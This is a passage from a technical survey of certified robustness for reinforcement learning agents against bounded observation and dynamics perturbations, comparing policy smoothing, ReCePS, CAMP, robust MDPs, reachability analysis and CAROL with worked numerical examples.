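Many threat models limit the change to each frame but not the total. If each of $H$ frames may change by up to $c$, the total is at most $c\sqrt{H}$, so the theorem applies with $B=c\sqrt{H}$. With $c=0.1\sigma$ and 100 steps, $B$ equals $\sigma$ and the 95% agent is still guaranteed 74%. With the same $c$ and 1,000 steps, $B$ is about $3.2\sigma$ and the guarantee falls to 6%, which is too low to be of much use.

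These budgets allow only very small pixel changes. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, changing every pixel of one 84 by 84 frame by a single grey level (1/255) has an $\ell_2$ size of 84/255, or 0.33. At a typical noise level for Atari games, $\sigma=0.1$, this barely visible change is $3.3\sigma$ and lowers the guarantee from 95% to 5%. The attack of Huang and colleagues, which changed every pixel by 0.001, would have an $\ell_2$ size of 0.84 over 100 frames, or more than $8\sigma$.

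### From probabilities to an expected reward

When a game's reward is a score rather than a win or a loss, the theorem applies separately to the probability of reaching each possible score. Suppose an agent scores at least one point in 99% of its noisy games, at least two in 95% and all three in 60%. Its average score is the sum of these probabilities, 2.54 points. For $B=\sigma$, the theorem guarantees that the probabilities under attack are at least 91%, 74% and 23%, so the average is at least 1.88 points.

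The probabilities are estimated from sample games, so they need a margin of error. A standard inequality bounds the error in the probabilities for all scores at once. With 10,000 games and 95% confidence, the margin is 1.4 percentage points.

Kumar and colleagues found a slightly better method for Cartpole, a task in which a cart has to keep a pole upright. The agent earns one point for every step that the pole stays up, to a maximum of 200. The pole has some probability of still being upright at each step, so they certified that probability for each of the 200 steps and added up the results. Each estimate had a confidence of 99.975%, which makes the confidence in the sum at least 95%.

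### In what sense the bound is tight

Kumar and colleagues also constructed a one-step game in which the bound is exact. The agent earns a reward only by taking the good action, which it does if the first number in its noisy observation is below a threshold. The defender sets the threshold so that this happens with probability $p$. An attacker who adds $B$ to the first number lowers the probability of a reward from $p$ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-B/\sigma)$.

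This rules out any better formula that uses only $p$, $B$ and $\sigma$ and holds for all games. The same construction also settles the case of an expected reward, because if the reward falls steadily as the first number rises, one attack pushes the probability of every score down to its limit at once.

A tight bound may still be far from what an attacker can achieve in Pong or on a road. A method that used some knowledge of the particular game could prove a stronger bound.

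### The experiments

Kumar and colleagues tested agents on Cartpole, Pong limited to one rally, Freeway limited to 250 steps, and Mountain Car, in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to climb a hill within 999 steps. They trained the agents with the noise on. An episode of one-rally Pong took up to half a second, so the 10,000 episodes needed for a certificate took a little over an hour.

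The Atari games in the experiments sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random. Without this randomness, an agent could be perfectly robust merely by memorising one winning series of moves and ignoring the screen.

For comparison, undefended agents were tested against an attacker that saves its budget for important moments. It perturbs a frame only if the resulting change of action would lower the Q-value by more than a set amount, and it stops as soon as the action changes. In Pong and Cartpole, the undefended agents scored below the certified minimum for the smoothed agents. The smoothed agents are therefore guaranteed to do better in those tasks against any permitted attack than the undefended agents did against this one. Undefended agents are easy to beat, though, and the comparison did not include agents hardened by training, such as SA-DQN.

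A similar attack on the smoothed agents did far less damage than the certificates allow. Either the bound is loose for these games or the attack was weak, and Kumar and colleagues could not determine which. Smoothed agents are hard to attack because the attacker plans against an average over 128 noise draws, but the agent acts on a single draw that the attacker cannot see. A perturbation that works on average may therefore fail on a particular frame.

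### Why the certificate fails on a full game of Pong

For a full game of Pong, the certificates are vacuous. The guaranteed score is no longer better than what an undefended agent achieves under attack.

Kumar and colleagues attribute the failure to the worst-case game in the proof, where a single perturbation can ruin all later rewards. But in Pong, a player who loses a rally loses one point, and only the positions of the paddles and the momentum of the ball carry over to the next rally.

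Suppose, for example, that a match had 21 independent rallies and the agent won each with a probability of 95%. An attacker who spread a budget of $3\sigma$ evenly would have about $0.65\sigma$ for each rally, and the agent would still win each with a probability of at least 84%. Policy smoothing cannot use the independence of the rallies. If the agent reaches some total score in 95% of its matches, the certificate guarantees only a 9% chance of reaching it against the same budget.

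Adding more noise doesn't solve the problem. An attacker needs $\sqrt{21}$, or about 4.6, times as much budget to spoil all 21 rallies as to spoil one. To keep the same ratio of budget to noise, the defender would need 4.6 times as much noise, and the agent would have to locate the ball in those noisier observations.

### What the theorem takes for granted

The theorem assumes that the attacker knows all the past noise but not the noise on the current frame. The guarantee fails if the attacker can predict that noise, for instance because the random number generator is weak. In a game of 100 steps that the agent loses if any noise draw exceeds about $3.28\sigma$, the agent has a 95% chance of winning without an attack. For an attack budget of $\sigma$, the theorem guarantees at least a 74% chance. But an attacker who could see each draw before choosing the perturbation would wait for one above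 $2.28\sigma$ and push it over the threshold, and the agent would win only 32% of its games.

The attacker may alter each frame only once, for a related reason. An agent that acts on four frames at a time keeps each frame in memory for several steps, along with the noise it added when the frame arrived. During those steps, the agent's moves may reveal something about that noise. The proof does not cover an attacker who can alter frames already in memory, because that attacker may partly know their noise.

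The defender measures the probability $p$ from games in an unchanged environment, which in Pong includes the scripted opponent. The rules of the game cancel out of the proof only if the game responds to a given history in the same way with and without an attack. If the opponent starts to play differently, $p$ changes, and the defender would have to measure it again.

### Other bounds on the total reward

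Wu and colleagues published a similar method, CROP-GRE, in the same year. It also plays whole games with noise, but limits the perturbation of each frame to $\varepsilon$. Its proof treats the episode as one long image and the attack as a single vector fixed before the noise is drawn. As the bridge example shows, this kind of proof does not cover an attacker who reacts.

The numbers from CROP-GRE still hold. Its better bound is on a percentile of the total reward, such as the median. The median reward under attack is at least as high as the reward at percentile $\Phi(-\varepsilon\sqrt{H}/\sigma)$ without an attack. If $\varepsilon\sqrt{H}=\sigma$, this is the 16th percentile, which about 84% of games without an attack reach or beat. The formula is the same as the one from policy smoothing with $B=\varepsilon\sqrt{H}$, so Kumar and colleagues' theorem supplies the missing proof.

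CROP-GRE also has a bound on the average reward, which subtracts

$$(J_{\max}-J_{\min})\,\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{H}}{\sigma}$$

from the average without an attack, where $J_{\min}$ and $J_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest possible totals. This bound is valid against attackers who react as well, because it is always weaker than policy smoothing's. Wu and colleagues themselves describe it as loose.

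Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2023), in *ReCePS*, set out to cover attackers with other kinds of limit. They measure how far an attack can move the probability distribution over whole episodes from its original form $p$ to a new form $q$. Their measure is an $f$-divergence, $D_f(q\|p)=\int f(dq/dp)\,dp$, where $f$ is a convex function with $f(1)=0$. They then look for the lowest average reward among all distributions within a divergence of $\epsilon_D$. This is a search over infinitely many dimensions, but it has an equivalent form with only two unknowns:

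$$\max_{\nu>0,\,\eta}\ \nu\Big[\eta-\mathbb{E}_p\,f^*\Big(\eta+\epsilon_D-\frac{J}{\nu}\Big)\Big]$$

Here $J$ is the total reward of an episode and $f^*$ is the convex conjugate of $f$. Mu and colleagues find the best $\nu$ and $\eta$ from 1,000 noisy episodes. They then compute the bound at 99% confidence from 10,000 further episodes.

Mu and colleagues claim to cover attackers who react, but their argument relies on an earlier proof. "To simplify the analysis", they assume that the attacker uses the whole budget on one number at the first step. For perturbed observations and Gaussian noise, this assumption doesn't weaken the guarantee, because Kumar and colleagues had already proved that this attacker is the worst case.

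One of the new certificates covers attacks whose $\ell_1$ norm over the whole episode is bounded. It uses total variation distance as its divergence, so the guaranteed win rate is $p$ minus that distance. In a later paper, Li and colleagues show that the distance is at most $2\Phi(B/2\sigma)-1$ for an $\ell_1$ budget of $B$. However, the original policy smoothing theorem already covers these attacks with the same $B$, because a perturbation's $\ell_2$ norm is never larger than its $\ell_1$ norm. That theorem also guarantees a higher win rate.

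Ignoring sampling error, the guaranteed win rates for an agent that wins 95% of its noisy games would be as follows. In the last row, $B = \varepsilon\sqrt{H}$.

| Bound | $B=\sigma$ | $B=2\sigma$ | $B=3\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy smoothing (Kumar and colleagues) | 74% | 36% | 9% |
| Total variation (Mu and colleagues) | 57% | 27% | 8% |
| Average-reward bound of CROP-GRE (Wu and colleagues) | 15% | 0% | 0% |

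Mu and colleagues also report that ReCePS gives higher guarantees than policy smoothing for $\ell_2$ attacks, especially on Freeway. With unlimited samples, a valid method of this type could not do so. ReCePS uses only the rewards of noisy games, and the one-step game shows that policy smoothing already gives the best guarantee that can be proved from those rewards. The paper's proof that its bound is at least as good as policy smoothing's also has a gap. It uses Jensen's inequality, which needs weights that add up to 1, but the weights are probabilities of exceeding various scores and generally add up to more. With a limited number of samples, ReCePS could still improve on policy smoothing if it needs a smaller margin for sampling error.

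The last new certificate in ReCePS covers an attacker who changes up to a set number of the agent's actions. Gaussian noise on the observations does not protect against this attack. Instead, the defender makes the agent occasionally choose a bad action at random, and the theorem multiplies the probabilities of these choices as if the best action at each step were known in advance. But in a real game, the best action depends on what has happened before, and the attacker's choice of when to act may too. The lemma of Kumar and colleagues doesn't solve this problem, because it relies on Gaussian noise.

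The gap can probably be closed. If the attacker has to commit before each random choice, each attacked step can increase the divergence by only a limited amount, however the attacker chose that step. But an attacker who sees the random choice first can save the budget whenever the agent picks a bad action without being attacked, and a proof would have to rule this out.

### Training for a larger guarantee

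The usual way to prepare an agent for policy smoothing is to train it with the noise on. Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *CAMP in the Odyssey*, train for the size of the certificate itself. They cannot optimise the guaranteed reward directly, because it comes from counting games and has no gradient. Their method, CAMP, instead widens the gap between the Q-values of the best action $a_1$ and the second-best action $a_2$ on noisy observations, by adding the penalty

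$$\lambda\,\max\big(0,\ \eta-[Q(a_1)-Q(a_2)]\big)$$

where $\eta$ is the desired gap and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

When Wang and colleagues added this penalty to ordinary training, the Q-values became too high and training grew unstable, so they used two networks. A reference network learns Q-values in the normal way, while the network that plays learns to choose the same actions with a wider gap. The finished agent gets its certificate from policy smoothing with 10,000 games. The link between the gap and the guaranteed reward is only a rule of thumb, but the certificate does not depend on it.

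The largest gain was on Cartpole with five frames of input and $\sigma=0.4$, where CAMP doubled the guaranteed reward for budgets from 0.2 to 1.0. The gains were smaller on Atari games, with $\sigma$ at 0.05 or 0.1. In one-rally Pong they were most noticeable for budgets between about 0.04 and 0.25. A budget of 0.25 is enough to change every pixel of a single frame by three quarters of a grey level. Training with CAMP took about twice as long on most tasks. For Pong, it took 28 hours on a graphics processor, compared with 13 without CAMP.

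Wang and colleagues also recorded the smallest gap between the two best actions over 10,000 games of Cartpole. It was zero for agents trained with noise alone, and at most 0.0002 with CAMP. Even after CAMP training, a tiny perturbation will change the action at some moments. A certificate for each action would fail at those moments, but one for the total reward can still hold.

Li and colleagues, in their paper of September 2026, change what the certificate measures. An average can hide rare disasters, so they extend ReCePS to the risk-sensitive quantity

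$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta J}\big],\qquad \beta<0$$

which is roughly the average reward minus $|\beta|/2$ times its variance. For an agent that wins one point in 95% of its games, and with $\beta=-0.6$, this value is 0.93. If an attack with $B=\sigma$ lowers the win rate to the guaranteed 74%, the value falls to 0.68.

Li and colleagues assume in their derivation that the attacker perturbs only the first state, reasoning that the effects carry through the rest of the episode. The lemma of Kumar and colleagues justifies this for $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ limits. But Li and colleagues state their framework for every $\ell_p$ norm with a finite $p$, and the assumption fails above $p=2$ because an attacker gains by spreading the perturbation over more steps. Under an $\ell_4$ limit, spreading it over 100 steps allows an $\ell_2$ size about three times as large as perturbing only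 the first step. The paper gives explicit thresholds only for $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$.

Li and colleagues also trained agents with different degrees of risk aversion. They call this the first effort to improve the certificates of learned policies rather than just compute them, although CAMP had done so the year before. On Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing task, the guarantees rose as the training value of $\beta$ went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8. They report the clearest gains for large budgets, where the evidence is weakest. With noise of $\sigma = 0.05$, the largest budgets are close to 1, or nearly 20 times $\sigma$. At budgets that large, no method that relies only on the rewards of noisy games can guarantee more than the worst possible reward.

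A simpler problem in the same paper shows why some caution helps. An agent observes a machine's wear on a scale from 0 to 10 and decides at each step whether to repair the machine at a cost of 2 or risk a breakdown that costs 5. The best policy is to repair once the wear passes a threshold. Risk-averse training lowers the threshold, so a worn machine is usually well past it, and a false reading is less likely to make the agent skip a repair. If the threshold is too low, the agent wastes money repairing machines that are still in good condition. The noise here is $\sigma = 0.5$, so a budget of 1 is only $2\sigma$, and the certificates can still distinguish good policies from bad ones in that range.

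## The view that the proof should cover the environment's dynamics

Certificates for single actions and for total reward cover false observations, but they hold only if the environment's dynamics stay fixed. In the repair problem of Li and colleagues, for example, the guarantee holds if a sensor misreports the machine's wear, but not if the machine wears out faster than the simulated one. A robot trained in simulation may also have to cope with a slippery floor, a heavier load or a weaker motor, and an attacker might cause any of these without tampering with its sensors. On this view, a certificate should hold for a set of possible dynamics.

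Operations research and control theory both offer such proofs. Those in operations research use tables of transition probabilities to bound the expected reward. Those in control theory use equations of motion to show that a physical system never reaches a dangerous state, or that it settles near a target.

### Robust Markov decision processes

A robust MDP replaces the single table of transition probabilities with a set of tables, and judges a policy by its reward under the worst one. In the simplest version, an adversary picks the worst probabilities separately for each state and action. The best value $v(s)$ that an agent can guarantee from state $s$ then satisfies the robust Bellman equation:

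$$v(s)=\max_a\ \min_{p\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s')\,v(s')\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal P_{s,a}$ is the set of possible probability distributions over the next state after action $a$ in state $s$. Without the minimum, this is the ordinary Bellman equation for an MDP.

Suppose a walking robot earns 1 at each step until it falls, after which it earns nothing. Its designers know only that the probability $p$ of a fall is between 0.01 and 0.05 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the value satisfies $v=1+0.99(1-p)v$. This gives 50.3 for $p=0.01$ and 16.8 for $p=0.05$, so the guaranteed value is 16.8.

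The robot may also have a slower gait that earns only 0.6 per step but has a fall probability between 0.01 and 0.02. The slow gait is worth 30.2 at best and 20.1 at worst, so the robust policy uses it, which raises the guarantee from 16.8 to 20.1. If the floor turns out to be good, the robot earns two fifths less than it could have.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) explains how to solve the equation by starting with any guess for $v$, putting it into the right-hand side, and repeating with the result. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most the discount factor $\gamma$, so when $\gamma = 0.99$, about 460 rounds are enough to cut the error to a hundredth of its initial size.

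The set of probabilities is usually an estimate from data with a margin of error. If the set contains the true probabilities with 95% confidence, the guaranteed value also holds with at least 95% confidence. The calculation needs such a set for every state and action, which is feasible for a problem with a modest number of states but not for Pong, where every possible screen is a state.

### Worst cases that change over time

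The adversary's freedom to choose separately is called rectangularity. A set of dynamics is s-rectangular if the choice for one state never restricts the choice for another. It is sa-rectangular if the choices for different actions in the same state are also independent. *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, by Wang and colleagues, illustrates the difference with a shop that orders stock each day. Under s-rectangularity, the adversary can make demand depend on the current stock but not on today's order. Under sa-rectangularity, it can make demand low whenever the shop orders a lot and high whenever it orders little, which is hard to imagine in a real market.

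Rectangularity determines whether an environment that changes at every step can do more harm than a fixed one. Iyengar and, separately, Nilim and El Ghaoui showed in 2005 that for sa-rectangular sets in the discounted infinite-horizon problem, the worst environment that may change at every step does no more harm to a stationary policy than the worst fixed one.

As with attacks on observations that have a separate limit for each frame, the adversary is solving an MDP of its own, so some stationary choice is optimal. Here its "actions" are the permitted transition probabilities, which rectangularity lets it choose separately in each state. The argument also applies to s-rectangular sets.

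The result can fail if the episode has a deadline, because the adversary's best choice may then depend on how much time is left. It can also fail for a policy that remembers the past. One of Grand-Clément's examples works like a guessing game. Each round takes two steps, and the agent opens one of two doors, one of which has a prize worth 1 behind it. The discount factor is again 0.99.

If the adversary can move the prize after seeing which door the agent picks, as an sa-rectangular set allows, the agent can guarantee nothing. If the adversary has to hide the prize before the agent picks, as in an s-rectangular set, an agent that always opens the same door still gets nothing, but one that tosses a coin guarantees 24.9. Good policies may therefore need randomness.

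Now suppose the prize is always behind the same unknown door. The agent can open a door at random, see whether the prize is there, and choose correctly in every later round. This guarantees 49.3, almost twice as much. But if the prize can move, the adversary will move it to the other door after the first round, and the same policy will earn only 0.5. A certificate for a policy that learns during an episode can therefore be correct for every fixed environment in a set and nearly worthless against an environment that changes.

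Learning helps here because the set has only two members, "always left" and "always right". If the set also contained every mixture of the two, such as a prize that lands behind either door with equal probability in each round, the agent could learn nothing useful from the worst member, and the best guarantee would drop back to 24.9. A set that contains all mixtures of its members is convex, and for s-rectangular sets, convexity guarantees that some stationary policy is optimal.

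### When dynamic programming gives the right answer

Most algorithms for robust reinforcement learning rely on dynamic programming to solve the robust Bellman equation. The equation does not account for what the agent or the adversary remembers, so its solution could be the wrong value for some combinations of the two. Wang and colleagues worked out when this happens by examining nine pairings under four sets of assumptions. In each pairing, the agent and the adversary can each be stationary, Markov (able to use the time step) or history-dependent.

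| Set of dynamics | Agent's choice of action | Pairings where the equation holds | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| sa-rectangular | Random or deterministic | 9 of 9 | Nowhere |
| s-rectangular, convex | Random | 9 of 9 | Nowhere |
| s-rectangular, not convex | Random | 7 of 9 | The agent uses the clock or its memory against a stationary adversary |
| s-rectangular, convex or not | Deterministic | 6 of 9 | The agent can use more information than the adversary |

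In each failure, the equation gives too low a value because the agent can learn something about the adversary and exploit it, as in the game with the fixed prize. Wang and colleagues recommend treating these cases as learning problems, and construct a policy that explores first and comes close to the best possible guarantee when the horizon is long.

The equation holds in every case with a history-dependent adversary. The most adaptive attacker is the easiest to analyse here, because an agent gains nothing from remembering the environment's past behaviour when the environment may change at any moment. *Learning Optimal Distributionally Robust Stochastic Control in Continuous State Spaces* (2024) extends parts of this theory to continuous states, such as positions and speeds, and also finds that stationary policies are optimal against history-dependent adversaries.

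### One unknown friction for every state

Rectangularity is a strong assumption about the physical world. Consider a delivery robot that alternates between a ramp, where it needs grip, and a loading bay, where it has to slide a crate along the floor. If the friction is $f$, on a scale from 0 to 1, the robot succeeds with probability $f$ on the ramp and $1-f$ in the bay. It receives a reward of 1 for each success.

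If friction is the same throughout the building, the worst case is $f=0$, where the robot fails on every ramp but succeeds in every bay, and earns 49.7 with a discount factor of 0.99. A rectangular analysis lets the adversary choose friction separately for each location, so it can set 0 for the ramp and 1 for the bay. The guaranteed reward then falls to 0, even though no building with constant friction could have both values.

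The difference between fixed and changing environments matters here too. An attacker who can alter the friction of the whole building between steps can lower it each time the robot reaches the ramp and raise it each time the robot reaches the bay, and the robot again earns 0. Grand-Clément proves with a similar two-state example that a changing environment can be strictly worse than any fixed one once the states share a parameter. The rectangular certificate therefore suits an attacker who can keep altering the floor, but it is far too pessimistic for an ordinary floor whose friction nobody has measured.

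A designer who rejects rectangularity faces harder problems, and Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem showed in 2013 that the best policy may then need to remember the past. One of Grand-Clément's examples has two states and a single unknown probability that governs every move. At a discount factor of 0.99, the best policy without memory guarantees −33.3, while a policy that observes one move and then acts on the more likely value of that probability guarantees −25.2.

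Computation is the larger obstacle. Even finding the worst case for a fixed policy is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known algorithm solves all large cases in a reasonable time. Grand-Clément adapts a proof in which the agent has no choices. The states can be pictured as towns connected by roads, with a reward of 1 for each visit to the home town. The adversary chooses the probability of taking each road, but the probabilities of arriving in each town must add up to 1, as must the probabilities of leaving it. Its choices in one town therefore limit its choices in others. The adversary wants to delay each return home, and with $n$ towns the average delay can be at most $n$ steps. It can push the reward down to the theoretical minimum only if some round trip visits every town exactly once. Deciding whether such a trip exists is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is NP-hard.

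Finding the policy with the best worst-case reward is NP-hard even when there are only two possible environments, each with its own table of transition probabilities.

### Sets between the two extremes

Some researchers look for sets that link the states but remain manageable. One proposal, r-rectangularity, builds every transition from a small number of unknown factors. The mixture of factors for each state and action is known, and the adversary chooses each factor separately. If the reward depends only on the current state and action, one choice of factors is worst for every state. Grand-Clément shows that the worst case is then the same as for the corresponding sa-rectangular set. This makes the problem easy to solve, but the guarantee is no less pessimistic than with the sa-rectangular set. If the reward also depends on the next state, the problem can be NP-hard even with a single factor.

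Another proposal lets the adversary make the environment depart from its normal behaviour at most $k$ times in an episode. Grand-Clément describes this model, which is known as "lightning does not strike twice". The limit resembles Kumar and colleagues' episode budget for observations. Adding the number of remaining deviations to the state makes the Bellman equation usable again. If the walking robot's fast gait normally has a fall probability of 0.01, and the adversary can raise it to 0.05 on at most ten steps, the adversary does the most harm by choosing the first ten. The guarantee is then 34.9 rather than 16.8.

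A third approach limits the total deviation over all states and actions. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes*, study sets that keep the whole table of transition probabilities within a given $\ell_p$ distance of a nominal table. Such a set is the union of infinitely many sa-rectangular sets, one for each way of dividing the total deviation among the states and actions. They used this structure to derive what they describe as the first algorithms for evaluating a policy under non-rectangular uncertainty, which far outperformed brute-force search. The result avoids the NP-hardness of the general problem, but uncertainty about friction does not naturally produce a set of this shape.

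The theory is less settled for agents that run indefinitely and are judged by their average reward per step. Rewards in the distant future are not discounted, and *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) notes that Bellman-type equations typically fail when states share parameters. Policies that use only the current state and time step may also be suboptimal in this setting.

### Reachability as a game against a disturbance

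Control theorists usually start from a physical model. The state $x$ consists of quantities such as positions and speeds, the controller applies an input $u$ (steering or braking), and a disturbance $d$ (wind, slopes or an attacker's push) stays within known bounds. The next state is $f(x,u,d)$. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes the states from which the controller can avoid failure whatever the disturbance does.

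Let $\ell(x)$ be a safety margin, such as the distance to the nearest wall, which is zero or negative when the system has failed. Set $V_0=\ell$ and compute

$$V_{k+1}(x)=\min\Big\{\ell(x),\ \max_u\min_d V_k\big(f(x,u,d)\big)\Big\}$$

$V_k(x)$ is the smallest margin over the next $k$ steps that the best controller can guarantee. If $V_k(x)$ stays above zero as $k$ grows, the state $x$ is safe. The Hamilton–Jacobi equation is the continuous-time version of this calculation. It is structured much like the robust Bellman equation, with the worst margin in place of the sum of rewards. The disturbance responds to the controller's current input, as an sa-rectangular adversary does. Both problems are zero-sum games, in which researchers can also measure a policy's exploitability.

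For example, suppose a car is heading for a wall. Its brakes can slow it by 6 metres per second squared, and a wet road or a slope can reduce that by up to 2. In the worst case the car slows by 4, so it needs $v^2/8$ metres to stop from a speed of $v$ metres per second. At 20 metres per second that is 50 metres, compared with 33 metres without any disturbance. The guarantee that the car can stop within this worst-case distance holds even if the disturbance varies from moment to moment in response to the driver.

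This calculation shows what the best controller could do. To certify a particular neural network, the analyst replaces $u$ with the network's own action and drops the maximum. Alternatively, the network can drive while the car is well inside the safe set, and a separate controller can brake at the edge. The guarantee then comes from the override and holds however unreliable the network is.

The standard method computes $V$ at every point of a grid. With 100 points for each variable, a grid over the car's distance and speed has 10,000 points. A system with six variables needs a trillion, and a drone in three dimensions, which has twelve variables, needs $10^{24}$. Grid calculations therefore rarely go beyond five or six variables. A neural network can approximate $V$ for larger systems, but the approximation counts as a proof only once someone has bounded its error.

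### Barrier and Lyapunov certificates

A barrier certificate avoids computing the whole safe set. It is a function $h$ that is negative at every dangerous state and non-negative at every permitted starting state. It also has to satisfy

$$h(x)\ge 0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad h\big(f(x,\pi(x),d)\big)\ge 0\quad\text{for every permitted } d$$

where $\pi$ is the policy. A system that starts with $h\ge 0$ then has $h\ge 0$ after one step, and by the same reasoning after two steps, and so on forever. For the car, distance minus $v^2/8$ is a barrier in continuous time for any policy that brakes fully whenever this quantity reaches zero.

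A Lyapunov certificate proves that a system settles down. It is a function that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and that decreases at every step. Under a persistent disturbance the system can't stay exactly at the target, so the function only has to decrease outside a small region around it. Suppose a hovering drone corrects half of its position error $x$ at each step, and wind can push it by up to 0.1 metres. The new error is at most $0.5|x|+0.1$, which is smaller than $|x|$ as long as $|x|$ is above 0.2. The drone therefore returns to within about 0.2 metres of its target. The same proof can cover the sensor as well as the dynamics. If an attacker can also shift the drone's position reading by up to 0.1 metres, the correction may be wrong by up to 0.05 metres, and the region grows to 0.3 metres.

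Certificates that cover the environment's dynamics do not weaken as the episode gets longer, unlike policy smoothing's guarantee when the perturbation to each frame is limited separately. They also cover history-dependent adversaries, because the certificate's condition holds for every allowed disturbance at every state. But they require a hard limit on the disturbance. Gaussian noise has no maximum, so if a drone's proof models wind this way, a rare gust could exceed any assumed limit, and the proof can only bound the probability of failure.

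Nobody can guess a suitable function for a complicated system, so researchers train a second neural network to serve as $h$ or as the Lyapunov function. Training checks the condition only at sampled points, so a verifier must then prove it for all the points in between. The verifier divides the state space into boxes and traces each box through the policy, the equations of motion and the certificate network, using the same kind of output bounds that CARRL uses. Where the bounds are too loose, it splits the box and tries again. If it finds a real violation, it adds that point to the training data, and training and verification repeat until no violation is left.

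The number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of state variables. Cutting each variable's range into ten parts gives 100 boxes for a pendulum with two variables and a trillion for a drone with twelve, although a good verifier can use fewer by leaving many boxes large. Complete proofs for neural networks have mostly dealt with pendulums, simplified cars and drones, which have roughly two to a dozen variables, while a camera image has thousands.

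The verifier also needs equations of motion that it can bound. Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation*, observe that many reinforcement learning methods either use a certificate supplied in advance by control theory or assume full knowledge of the environment. Both requirements are awkward in reinforcement learning, where agents normally learn by trial and error because nobody has written down the dynamics. If the equations are wrong, even a correct proof guarantees nothing about the real machine.

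### A certificate computed on a learned model

Yang and colleagues therefore learn the equations as well. Their method, CAROL, trains a neural network to predict the next state and reward from the current state and action, then computes the certificate on this learned model. The attacker may alter only the agent's observations, by at most $\epsilon$ for each variable. The proof covers the dynamics because the learned model may be wrong about them.

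To compute the bound, CAROL draws a starting state and fixes the random noise for one episode. It builds a box around the state that contains every observation the attacker could produce, and passes the box through the policy to get a box of possible actions. It passes these through the learned model to get a box of next states, and widens that box by the model's error $\varepsilon_E$. It repeats this for $T$ steps, adding up the lowest possible rewards, and averages the totals over $N$ episodes.

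Yang and colleagues work through a two-step example. The state starts at 1, the policy's action equals the observed state, and both the reward and the average next state equal the state plus the action. Without an attack, the expected total reward is 6. If the attacker can shift each observation by up to 0.5, the first action is between 0.5 and 1.5 and the second state between 1.5 and 2.5. The second action is then between 1 and 3, and the total is between 4 and 8. The lower limit is exact here, since an attacker who subtracts 0.5 from both observations reduces the total to 4. If the model's prediction of the second state could also be off by 0.1, the guarantee would fall to 3.8.

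The formal threat model assumes a stationary adversary, but the bound also covers history-dependent attackers because the boxes contain every permitted perturbation at every step. Unlike policy smoothing's guarantee, the bound holds against an attacker who knows all the noise in advance, because the method fixes the noise before computing the worst case.

### How model error enters the bound

A learned model is never right everywhere. Yang and colleagues assume that its prediction is within $\varepsilon_E$ of the truth with probability at least $1-\delta_E$ for any state and action. They then prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true expected reward $R$ under the worst attack satisfies

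$$R\ \ge\ \hat R^{\#}-\frac{1}{\sqrt\delta}\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}[R^{\#}]}{N}}-\big(1-(1-\delta_E)^T\big)\,C$$

$\hat R^{\#}$ is the average the algorithm computes. The second term accounts for the limited number of sampled episodes. With 25 episodes and 95% confidence, it is about 0.9 standard deviations of the computed reward.

The last term accounts for prediction errors larger than $\varepsilon_E$. In the experiments, $\delta_E$ is 0.1, so the probability of at least one such error could be as high as 65% over 10 steps and 88% over 20. The constant $C$ bounds the damage from these errors and also grows with the horizon. If the policy and the model together multiply an error by 1.5 at each step, $C$ is about 64 times as large for 20 steps as for 10.

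The certified rewards in the experiments are values of $\hat R^{\#}$, which already include the widening by $\varepsilon_E$, but Yang and colleagues do not subtract the other two terms. The rewards are useful for comparing policies, but they are higher than what the theorem guarantees. As printed, a variant of the theorem for discrete states subtracts the full range of possible rewards over the episode, which makes the bound vacuous. The proof multiplies that range by the probability of a model error, so the factor's absence from the printed theorem appears to be a slip.

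The accuracy assumption is also hard to check. Yang and colleagues measured the error on data held back from training, but the theorem applies only if the error stays within the limit for every state and action. An attack may push a robot into positions that its normal movements never produce, where the model has few training examples. The method also requires the environment's noise to be independent of the state, so it doesn't cover a floor with a few unpredictable patches.

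### CAROL's results on simulated robots

Yang and colleagues tested CAROL on Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant, four simulated robots that have to hop, walk or run. They believed these were the largest environments used in certified reinforcement learning at the time. They compared CAROL with methods including continuous-action versions of SA-MDP and RADIAL, which limit the effect of an attack one step at a time.

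A policy could score well because its own model is wrong in its favour. For a fairer comparison, Yang and colleagues also trained five separate models on data from other policies. CAROL's certified rewards were slightly lower on these models, but consistently higher than those of the other methods. Under an actual attack, CAROL had the highest average reward on Ant and HalfCheetah and about the same as the best alternative on Hopper, but its average on Walker2d was lower than SA-MDP's.

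Yang and colleagues trained and attacked the robots with the same perturbation sizes, 0.05 or 0.075, but computed the main certificates for 1/255, which is 13 to 19 times smaller. Even at that size, CAROL could no longer certify a good reward for Ant at 10 steps or for HalfCheetah at 20, while a full episode lasts up to 1,000 steps.

Part of the loss comes from loose interval bounds, whose error builds up from step to step. If a robot's policy corrects half of its position error at each step, the true range of errors halves every time. Plain interval arithmetic adds the widths of the error and the correction, so the computed range grows by half. After 10 steps, the computed range is about 58 times as wide as at the start, while the true range has shrunk to about a thousandth of its original width. Yang and colleagues used a tighter method for the final certificates than for training, but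 they name this build-up of approximation error as one of the main obstacles to longer horizons. More precise shapes than boxes would help but would require more computation.

CAROL does not yet certify a policy against an attacker who changes the dynamics. Yang and colleagues leave that to future work. The calculation could account for a bounded disturbance by widening each box of next states further. For example, if a robot could be pushed by up to 0.05 at each step, each box would need to be wider by 0.05 on every side, and the certified reward would fall even faster.

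## The view that the adversary should be treated as a player

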